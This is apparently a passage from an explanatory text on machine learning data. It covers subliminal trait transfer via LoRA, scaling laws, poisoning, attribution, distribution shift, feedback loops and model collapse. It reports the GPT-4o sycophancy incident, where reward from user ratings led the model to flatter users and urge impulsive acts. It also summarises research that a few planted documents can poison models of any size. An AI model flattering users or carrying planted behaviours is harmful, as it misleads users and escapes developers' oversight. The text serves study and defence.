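In some cases the student says "cat" far more often than before. The two weights from earlier show how this could happen. Suppose the teacher has weights (2, 1) and the student has weights (1, 0). If the student trains only on the teacher's answer to B, which is 3, it also ends at (2, 1), so it gives the teacher's answer to A without having seen it. A student that starts at (0, 1) ends at (1, 2) and gives a different answer to A. The comparison is loose because the teacher's preference in the real experiment comes from an instruction. Researchers have traced the effect to the digits on which teacher and student would have chosen differently. If training ignores those digits, the effect disappears.

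Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is, using 10,000 number lists for each data set. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate depended heavily on the rank of the LoRA correction:

| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention wolves | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

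The effect vanished with full fine-tuning. It also depended on the standard instruction that introduces the model as Qwen. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the rate at rank 32 fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals they tested this way. They found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1.

They conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA and an unreliable way to pass on a trait. The evidence for this is good in open models, but the effect was most reliable in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service changes the weights. Even if the effect is an artefact of LoRA, it can still matter in practice because so many people use LoRA.

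### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were using in ChatGPT. Further training had made the model markedly more *sycophantic*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

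The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change in rewards can reverse a model's behaviour. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up a fraction r of the total reward, the honest answer scores higher as long as

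0.8(1 − r) + 0.5r > 0.6(1 − r) + 0.9r

which is true for r below one third. At r = 0.3, training favours honesty, and at r = 0.4 it favours flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish tests of each change on its own, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The company relied on the good results and released the version, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a release.

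## What changes when the training data grow?

More training data can make the numbers in a learned rule more accurate, or it can lead training to a different rule. The numbers improve gradually and fairly predictably. Training can switch to a different rule much more quickly, and the new rule isn't always better.

### Sampling error

In an earlier example, a word occurred in ten training emails, seven of them spam, so the model predicted a spam probability of 0.7. Another ten emails might have given 0.5 or 0.8. If the true frequency is p, the typical size of this sampling error for n emails is

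√(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.7, this error is 0.14 with 10 emails, 0.014 with 1,000 and 0.0014 with 100,000. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many emails.

The formula assumes that the emails are independent draws from the mail the filter will classify. Copying ten emails a hundred times produces 1,000 emails, but the error stays at 0.14. A million more records from the same hospitals would only have made the pneumonia models estimate the misleading link between asthma and survival more precisely.

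### The scaling law

A language model's loss on new text also falls smoothly as the model and its training data grow, as mentioned earlier. The best-known formula for this curve comes from a 2022 study at DeepMind:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) explains the three terms. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Researchers fit the constants to many small training runs, then use the fitted constants to forecast the loss of a large one.

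The 2022 study gave B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. The data term is 410.7 / 1,202 = 0.34 with 100 billion tokens and 410.7 / 2,291 = 0.18 with a trillion. The difference of 0.16 means the model gives the correct token about 18% more probability on average. At this rate, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text.

DeepMind used these results to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. According to Hanada, it outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained with the same computing budget but on a quarter as much text.

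The original constants are now mainly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart and estimated B = 2,085, b = 0.366 and E = 1.82, compared with the original E = 1.69. With their constants, the same tenfold increase in text lowers the data term from 0.20 to 0.085. The original researchers' fitting program stopped too early, and they also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

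The square-root rule helped expose the mistake. The 2022 study reported a margin of error only 0.001 wide for the exponent that describes how fast the best model size grows with computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but the study had probably used fewer than 500.

### How far can the curve be extended?

Forecasts can still be unreliable when the constants are fitted properly. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for constants that fit the data at least as well as those from the standard method. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in the data. The computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves, depending on the data set.

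Poor fitting caused some of this spread, but not all of it. In an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit differed by a factor of 75. Breiman's 32 neural networks had the same problem, but here it arises with only five constants.

Researchers also disagree about what sets the exponents. The usual explanation is that some patterns in data are common and many are rare, and that models learn the common ones first. The exponent then depends on how quickly the patterns get rarer. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue instead that b is about one third for language models regardless of such details. They attribute this to softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities and makes the gradients shrink at a characteristic rate as predictions improve. On their view, the data mainly affect B, and the number of steps, rather than the supply of new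 text, may limit training if the text is good and varied enough.

Both estimates for Chinchilla, 0.28 and 0.37, are close to one third. But *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits the same formula to data on biological cells and gets 0.57. That fit used only 22 combinations of model and data size, so some of the difference could come from the kind of ambiguity that Mlodozeniec and Frei found. Liu and Gore's argument also might not carry over from text to cells.

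### When a different rule takes over

A model can change how it makes predictions even while its loss falls smoothly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains such changes with the principle of minimum description length. To send someone the labels of a data set in as few bits as possible, you first send a rule, then whatever extra information the receiver needs to get each label right. The total length of the message is the length of the rule, which is fixed, plus the rule's average log loss in bits multiplied by the number of examples.

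Suppose a shortcut costs 100 bits plus 0.30 per example, and a robust rule costs 1,000 bits plus 0.05. (A rule that is right 95% of the time costs about 0.29 bits per example, and one that is right 99.4% of the time costs about 0.05.)

| Examples | Shortcut | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 bits | 1,050 bits |
| 3,600 | 1,180 bits | 1,180 bits |
| 10,000 | 3,100 bits | 1,500 bits |

The robust rule uses 0.25 fewer bits per example than the shortcut but 900 more fixed bits, so the two totals are equal at 900 / 0.25 = 3,600 examples. An algorithm that minimises the total uses the shortcut below that number and the robust rule above it. If the shortcut had fewer exceptions and used only 0.10 bits per example, the switch would come at 18,000 examples. Pretraining could instead lower the switch point from 3,600 to 1,200 examples, if the pretrained model already contained most of what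 the robust rule needs and the rule's fixed bits fell to 400.

If the shortcut has no exceptions, no other rule can predict the training labels better, and the model never switches to one. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for longer training instead of more data. The network reached 58.5% accuracy on clean images when an added shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images, but only 10.2%, about the same as guessing, when the shortcut always matched.

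### When more data make a model less robust

Marty and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained to classify handwritten digits by whether they were 5 or higher. In the first experiment, the digit's shape always indicated the right answer, and its colour did so 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and on shape when trained on more.

For another experiment, they flipped 15% of the labels at random, so shape could predict at most 85% of them. The images came from two artificial sources. In one, red went with the label "5 or higher" and green with "below 5". The other reversed the colours, so colour alone could not predict the label. Each image also carried one of 100 watermarks, 50 for each source. A network that memorised which watermarks belonged to which source could combine them with colour to predict every label.

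With a moderate number of images, the networks relied mostly on shape. With more, they switched to the watermarks and colours. This improved their accuracy on new images from the same two sources, but the rule would fail on images from a third source with different watermarks. In the example with bits, this corresponds to adding a third rule that takes 10,000 bits plus 0.01 per example. Above 225,000 examples, it needs fewer bits in total than the robust rule, which is therefore best only between 3,600 and 225,000 examples.

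When the researchers varied the noise and the number of watermarks, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, they measured the fixed cost of each rule by how much data a network needed to learn it on its own, so the close match partly reflects the less surprising fact that networks rely first on whatever they learn fastest. The networks were also small, and they moved gradually from one predictor to the next, whereas in the theory they switch abruptly.

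Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can sometimes keep a model robust, but few developers would know how much data is too much. Their results also support using more varied data, which is more practical, because models stopped relying on shape later when there were more watermarks to memorise. Similarly, X-rays from additional hospitals might make it harder for a model to rely on each hospital's peculiarities, while more X-rays from the same hospitals would make it easier.

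*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off in transformers. One task was to predict the next ball drawn from an urn, given the balls drawn so far. A model can memorise the urns used in training and work out which one the balls are coming from, or it can count the colours drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Models memorised the urns when trained on few of them and learned to count when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they first counted and later switched to memorising, so further training on the same urns made them worse at predicting draws from new ones.

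### Rare facts and repeated text

A bigger random sample contains more rare cases, but their share stays the same. If one patient in 1,000 has a certain condition, 10,000 records contain about ten such patients. Getting to 100 takes about 90,000 more random records, or 90 records collected specifically from patients with that condition.

A source's share of the training text can determine whether a language model learns anything from it. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed 320,000 invented biographies into web text and trained a model with 70 million parameters. When the biographies made up 25% of the text or less, the model could recall almost none of them. Above 30%, recall began to rise steadily. Longer training hardly helped; at 20%, the model still recalled almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000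 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. Suppose that one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 10 points or the loss on web text by 2. If biographies make up a share r of the data, using the unit for them lowers the average loss more only if

10r > 2(1 − r)

which means that r must be above one sixth. Longer training doesn't change r, so it doesn't change the answer. A bigger model has already learned more of the useful patterns in web text, so another unit might lower that loss by only 1 point. The threshold then falls to one eleventh. A data source that looks worthless in a test with small models may therefore help a large one. Gu and colleagues also found that removing some of the biographies at random could increase the total number the model learned, because each remaining one then appeared more often.

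When good text runs out, developers can train on the same text several times. At first, a repeated token is worth almost as much as a new one. But Lovelace and colleagues, who trained hundreds of models on up to 16 passes over the same text, found that repetition eventually raises the loss on new text. They add a penalty to the scaling law, which in its simplest form is

P × (extra passes) × (parameters / unique tokens)

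where P is a constant. Each extra pass adds the same penalty but lowers the data term by less than the one before, so at some point another pass does more harm than good. This happens sooner for larger models and smaller data sets.

With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation, the best choice under the 2022 formula was a model with 700 million parameters, trained for ten passes over the data. Under a more detailed version of the new formula, it was a model with 2.2 billion parameters, trained for three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model's loss was about 0.14 lower. Much stronger weight decay than usual also reduced the penalty by about 70%.

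Whether a model memorises a passage depends partly on similar passages elsewhere in the training data. Barez and colleagues describe research in which deleting some people's personal information made a model memorise more of what remained.

### Planted data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that a small and nearly constant number of malicious documents planted in the training data affected models of very different sizes, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. This seems to contradict the result about biographies, but a single planted behaviour probably takes up far less capacity than hundreds of thousands of separate facts. According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean data can even strengthen a planted effect, so developers can't assume that a larger data set is safer.

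### Which examples produced a behaviour?

*Training-data attribution* tries to trace a model's output back to particular training examples. The simplest method looks for copied text. Barez and colleagues describe OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of training tokens for the longest passages that match a model's output word for word. Such matches can reveal possible memorisation, but they can't explain an answer that combines many sources.

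Another approach is to work out how the output would change if an example had been missing from training. For the three points used earlier, (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 5), the best line predicts 6.33 at x = 4. Without the third point, the line would be y = 1 + x and would predict 5, so that point raised the prediction by 1.33.

Retraining a language model without each document in turn would be far too expensive. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from the trained model. They calculate how the parameters would respond to a tiny change in one example's weight, and then how the output would respond to the parameters. An example has a strong influence if its gradient and the output's gradient point in similar or opposite directions, after a correction for how the loss curves. To estimate the effect of removing an example, the method assumes that the response to a tiny change continues in a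 straight line. For the three points, this gives

| Point | Actual contribution to the prediction at x = 4 | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.67 | −0.11 |
| (2, 3) | −0.17 | −0.11 |
| (3, 5) | 1.33 | 0.22 |

The signs are right, but the estimate for the third point is six times too small, and the other two points look equally important when they aren't. The errors are this large because each point is a third of the data. A single document is a much smaller share of a huge training set, but the formula has other problems with language models. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens, and the curvature correction takes too much computation to calculate exactly.

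*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such estimates work. The researchers removed all the sentences they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a mention of both parts of a fact, and trained a second model without them. If only the original model got a test item right, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then took the ten sentences that each of three versions of the method ranked as most influential for that item, and counted how many came from the removed set.

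The best results ranged from 86% for sentences like "There are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, at most 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both parts of the fact in one collection of text, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. Many of the others were still relevant. For the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they often mentioned only Paris. A plain word search found the reflexives perfectly but did worse than influence functions on facts.

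There may often be no small set of training examples responsible for a model getting a fact right. The model trained on Wikipedia correctly predicted 20.5% of the facts that Wikipedia covered reasonably well, and removing the supporting sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. The filter may have missed some sentences, but a model can also predict a capital from related facts or from how often a city is mentioned.

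*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. Attribution can therefore suggest which examples to investigate, but proving that they were responsible requires retraining the model without them, ideally more than once, because the random seed can also change the result. This limitation matters if people use attribution to decide who gets paid for training data or who is blamed for a model's behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim.

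## What happens when the world changes, or the model changes its own data?

A trained model keeps the correlations from its training data until someone trains it again. Meanwhile, the world may change, and the model's own predictions may help change it.

### Three ways for the data to shift

Suppose a lender knows only whether each applicant is salaried or self-employed. In the training data, 20% of applicants are self-employed. The default rate is 5% for salaried borrowers and 20% for self-employed ones, or 8% overall, and the model has learned these rates. Researchers distinguish three kinds of *distribution shift*:

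- **Covariate shift** changes the mix of inputs. An advertising campaign attracts self-employed people, who now make up half of all applicants.
- **Label shift** changes the frequency of outcomes. A recession doubles the overall default rate to 16%, but defaulters as a group still have the same mix of jobs as before, and so do people who repay.
- **Concept drift** changes the relation between inputs and outcomes. A new tax makes it harder for self-employed people to repay, and the applicants otherwise stay the same.

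| | Self-employed applicants | Default rate, salaried | Default rate, self-employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 20% | 5% | 20% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Label shift | 22.6% | 10.3% | 35.4% |
| Concept drift | 20% | 5% | 30% |

After the advertising campaign, the overall default rate rises to 12.5%, but the model's two predictions are still right. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves more generally that a new mix of inputs leaves the best prediction for each input unchanged, as long as every kind of input still occurs. A model too simple to fit every kind of applicant may need refitting, but the lender can do this with the old labels by counting each self-employed borrower in the old data 2.5 times and each salaried one 0.625 times to match the new mix.

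The lender can also correct for the recession without new labels. In the old data, half of the defaulters and 17.4% of the other borrowers were self-employed. If the new default rate is r, the self-employed share of applicants should be

0.5r + 0.174(1 − r)

The lender sees a share of 22.6%, which gives r = 16%. Multiplying the odds of default in each group by 2.19 then gives the new rates in the table.

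The new tax doesn't change the applications, so the lender needs new repayment records, which can take years to arrive. In the other two cases, the lender can correct the model without new labels, but only if it already knows what kind of shift has happened. A small advertising campaign could also raise the self-employed share to 22.6%. The applications would then look the same as in the recession, but the old default rates would still be right.

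### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used web searches to estimate how many visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) typically arrived two weeks late. Google compared 50 million search terms with only 1,152 data points, so some terms were bound to match by chance. The developers removed terms that merely followed the same seasons, such as searches about high-school basketball, but the model had still partly learned to detect winter. It missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which didn't follow the usual season.

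Google updated the model that year, and the new version failed in a different way. From August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in the winter of 2012–13 they reached more than double the CDC's figures. Changes to Google's search engine are a likelier cause than news reports about flu, which may have made healthy people search more but can't explain errors lasting two years. In 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could increase flu searches even if flu itself didn't increase. The evidence is circumstantial, partly because Google never published the 45 terms in the model.

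A simple projection from the CDC's older reports had a 36% smaller average error than Flu Trends. Combining the two, with regular corrections for recent errors, cut Flu Trends' error by more than half. The searches still contained useful information about flu, but the model needed new weights.

### How quickly do medical models decay?

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* replays five years of records to test a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Between 2019 and 2024, the model's AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 without retraining, but only from 0.851 to 0.838 with weekly retraining. The error in predicted daily bed demand rose from 2.7 to 10.6 without retraining and fell from 2.5 to 1.8 with it. Monthly retraining worked about as well as weekly.

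The bed error grew much more than the AUC fell, partly because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. In the lender's recession, the model would underestimate every borrower's risk but still rank self-employed borrowers above salaried ones. Its AUC wouldn't change, so someone who monitored only AUC would miss the problem.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a similar simulation, in which retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893 and retraining every three months brought no further gain. Without retraining, the model deteriorated mostly between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

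Other models have lasted well. Every month, Public Health Scotland calculates almost everyone in Scotland's risk of emergency admission to hospital, and it used one version of its model from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) tested whether its successor could also run without updates. They trained a model on records up to May 2014 and found no significant decline in the accuracy of its predictions up to three years later. Patients' old scores did become less accurate as they aged and fell ill, but running the same model on their latest records solved that.

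The new version ranks patients somewhat better than the old one, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.78. The 50,000 people it rated most at risk included about 4,000 more who went on to have an emergency admission or die than the old version's top 50,000. But the new version uses new methods as well as newer data, so this gain doesn't measure how far the old model had decayed.

How quickly a model loses accuracy may also depend on its type. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*, every model lost accuracy over time, and a neural network lost it about twice as fast as boosted trees. The boosted trees performed best at first but had fallen behind a random forest by March 2019. By contrast, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* reports stable AUCs for predicting kidney injury, delirium and sepsis at two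 hospitals. These results don't support any standard retraining schedule, so hospitals have to measure their own models' performance.

### Labels that depend on the model

Scottish doctors can use the risk score to prevent admissions. If they succeed with a high-risk patient, the records show that the patient stayed out of hospital, and a new model trained on those records may learn to rate similar patients as low-risk. This is the asthma problem again, except that a model's own prediction led to the treatment.

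A lender's decisions affect its data even more directly, because it learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It makes errors that lead to rejection last longer than errors that lead to acceptance. Suppose the lender rejects any group with an estimated default rate above 15%, and the true rate among taxi drivers is 10%. It lends to ten taxi drivers, and two default. (The chance of two or more defaults is 26%.) The estimate is now 20%, so the lender stops lending to taxi drivers and gets no new repayment data to correct it. If none of the ten had defaulted, the estimate would have been too low, but the lender would have kept lending and soon discovered the mistake.

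One remedy is exploration, as in reinforcement learning. If the lender accepts a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise reject, 2,000 such taxi drivers provide 100 labels. The typical sampling error is then 3 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell 10% from 20%. The lender pays for this information through extra defaults.

Police patrols can create a similar loop. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but the records start at 60 crimes in A and 40 in B, perhaps by chance. Every patrol goes to the district with more recorded crimes, and patrols record 50 crimes per round wherever they go.

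| Round | Records in A | Records in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 1 | 110 | 40 | 70 |
| 2 | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| 3 | 210 | 40 | 170 |

Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records would slow the loop but not correct the error. With 60% of the patrols, A would get 30 new records and B would get 20, so A's share of the records would stay at 60%. Dividing each district's new records by its patrol time would show that the districts are equal, but only if some patrols go to B. In practice, residents also report crimes, which weakens the loop if they report equally often in both districts.

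### When does retraining settle down?

*Performative Prediction* (2020) gives a general theory of models that influence the outcomes they predict. It calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data its own use produces, so retraining doesn't change it. A stable model can still be wrong about the world. If a model predicts 50 recorded crimes per round in area A and none in area B, and the police therefore patrol only A, the new records will match the prediction exactly, even if crimes also happen in B.

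Hardt gives the example of a video site that predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose a video's quality alone earns it 2 minutes, and each predicted minute adds k minutes through better placement. Retraining then sets

new prediction = 2 + k × old prediction

Starting from 0, with k = 0.5, the first four predictions are 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75, and later ones approach 4. With k = 1.5, the first four are 2, 5, 9.5 and 16.25, and the predictions keep growing.

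*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives a general condition, ε < γ/β, that guarantees retraining will converge to a single stable model. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient can change. The guarantee doesn't cover most neural networks, because it requires a loss that curves upwards everywhere.

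Hardt's own result covers strong feedback. Adding the squared prediction to the loss as a penalty halves each new prediction. With k = 1.5, the predictions are 1, 1.75 and 2.31, and they eventually settle at 4. A video whose quality earns it 1 minute settles at 2. The predictions rank the two videos correctly, though neither number is the true quality. Hardt concludes that even if clicks depend 90% on a site's ranking and 10% on quality, retraining will eventually settle on quality.

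That conclusion depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. Suppose the weaker video benefits more from a prominent position, with k = 1.8. By Hardt's formula for unequal feedback, its prediction settles at 1 / (2 − 1.8) = 5, above the better video's 4. The theorem also doesn't cover the patrol example, because all the patrols switch districts at once when one district's total passes the other's.

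### Model collapse

Language models influence their own data when their output ends up on the web and later models train on it. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported that repeated training on such output makes models lose rare cases, a form of *model collapse*. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any decline in performance as models train on more and more generated data.

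*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* explains the loss with count-based models. If a word has frequency p, the chance that it is missing from M generated words is

(1 − p)^M

The chance that a word never appears in 10,000 generated words is 0.005% if its frequency is 1 in 1,000, and 37% if its frequency is 1 in 10,000. On average, the rarer word's frequency stays the same. But if the word is missing from the generated text and the next model learns only from that text, the word can't come back. Gene variants disappear from small populations in the same way. Longer phrases are rarer than single words, so they tend to vanish earlier. In an experiment with Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, ten rounds of generating text and refitting a three-word model removed rare contexts and made the text more generic. Large language models give unseen phrases some probability, so their losses should be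 less abrupt.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argues that collapse depends on throwing the old data away. Suppose each model estimates an average from a batch of examples that the previous model generated, and each batch adds a random error with variance v. If each batch replaces the last, the variance after G rounds is Gv. If the batches accumulate, batch number k is only 1/k of the data, so it adds only v/k². The total is

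v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times v. After 100 rounds, the typical error is 10 times its original size with replacement and 1.28 times with accumulation. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) takes its title from this limit.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this by reporting that collapse persists unless the share of synthetic data shrinks towards zero. But it compares a mixture with real data alone and holds the total amount of data fixed, so each synthetic example replaces a real one. A model trained on the mixture can do worse than one trained on real data alone without getting steadily worse over time.

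Fresh real data can also repair a model that started out wrong. In Hardt's analysis, if 10% of each round's data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by 10% per round, falling to a tenth of its original size after 22 rounds. If developers instead add the same mixture to a growing pool and never discard anything, the same improvement takes billions of rounds. Keeping old data therefore preserves any mistakes in the starting set along with whatever was good in it. The analysis assumes unlimited data in each round, so it doesn't account for rare words disappearing by chance.

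People also choose which generated text to publish, and *Drift and selection* shows that the effect depends on how they choose. If they publish whatever models typically write, the text gradually loses all patterns longer than the models' context. If they select for correctness or quality, longer patterns can survive. But publishing only finished proofs and working code removes the failed attempts from which a later model could learn how to search for a proof or fix a bug.

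### Monitoring and updating a model in use

A model's operators can monitor its inputs immediately, but they have to wait for outcomes. The lender would notice the effect of an advertising campaign within days, but might not notice the effect of the tax until borrowers missed payments. Retraining is also risky because new data can contain the model's own mistakes and further training can cause forgetting. A cautious developer therefore updates in stages, first running the new model alongside the old one without affecting decisions, then using it for a small group of users. The developer keeps the old version available in case something goes wrong.

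Medical regulators have a further problem, because they approve a particular version of a device, and a significant change would normally need another application. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. According to IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published by an international forum of regulators, such a plan has three parts:

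1. a description of each planned change
2. the tests, the results the new version must achieve, and the way the manufacturer will release it and inform users
3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Once the regulator authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without asking again, provided the device's intended use stays the same. The manufacturer must not release a change that fails its tests, and changing the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation. A plan can cover the same update for all hospitals or different updates for different hospitals. Local updates are useful when patients differ between hospitals, but they create more versions to monitor.

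*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under such a plan. Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and runs the old model when these are missing. On the same 300 patients, it detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0%, and correctly ruled out the disease in 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, so chance could explain the improvement. The plan required only that the new version meet minimum standards on both measures, with good evidence that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on either. The new version met these requirements.

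The test shows that the update probably did no serious harm, but it doesn't show that the model has kept up with changes in the world. The test patients came from records collected between 2005 and 2018, and the new version learned from the same group of patients as the old one. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA, which makes Fibresolve.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is dated August 2025, and its recommendations are not binding. The FDA has not yet settled how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, such as chatbots. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, some about monitoring devices after release. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's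 *GenAI* reports that it has drawn more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.
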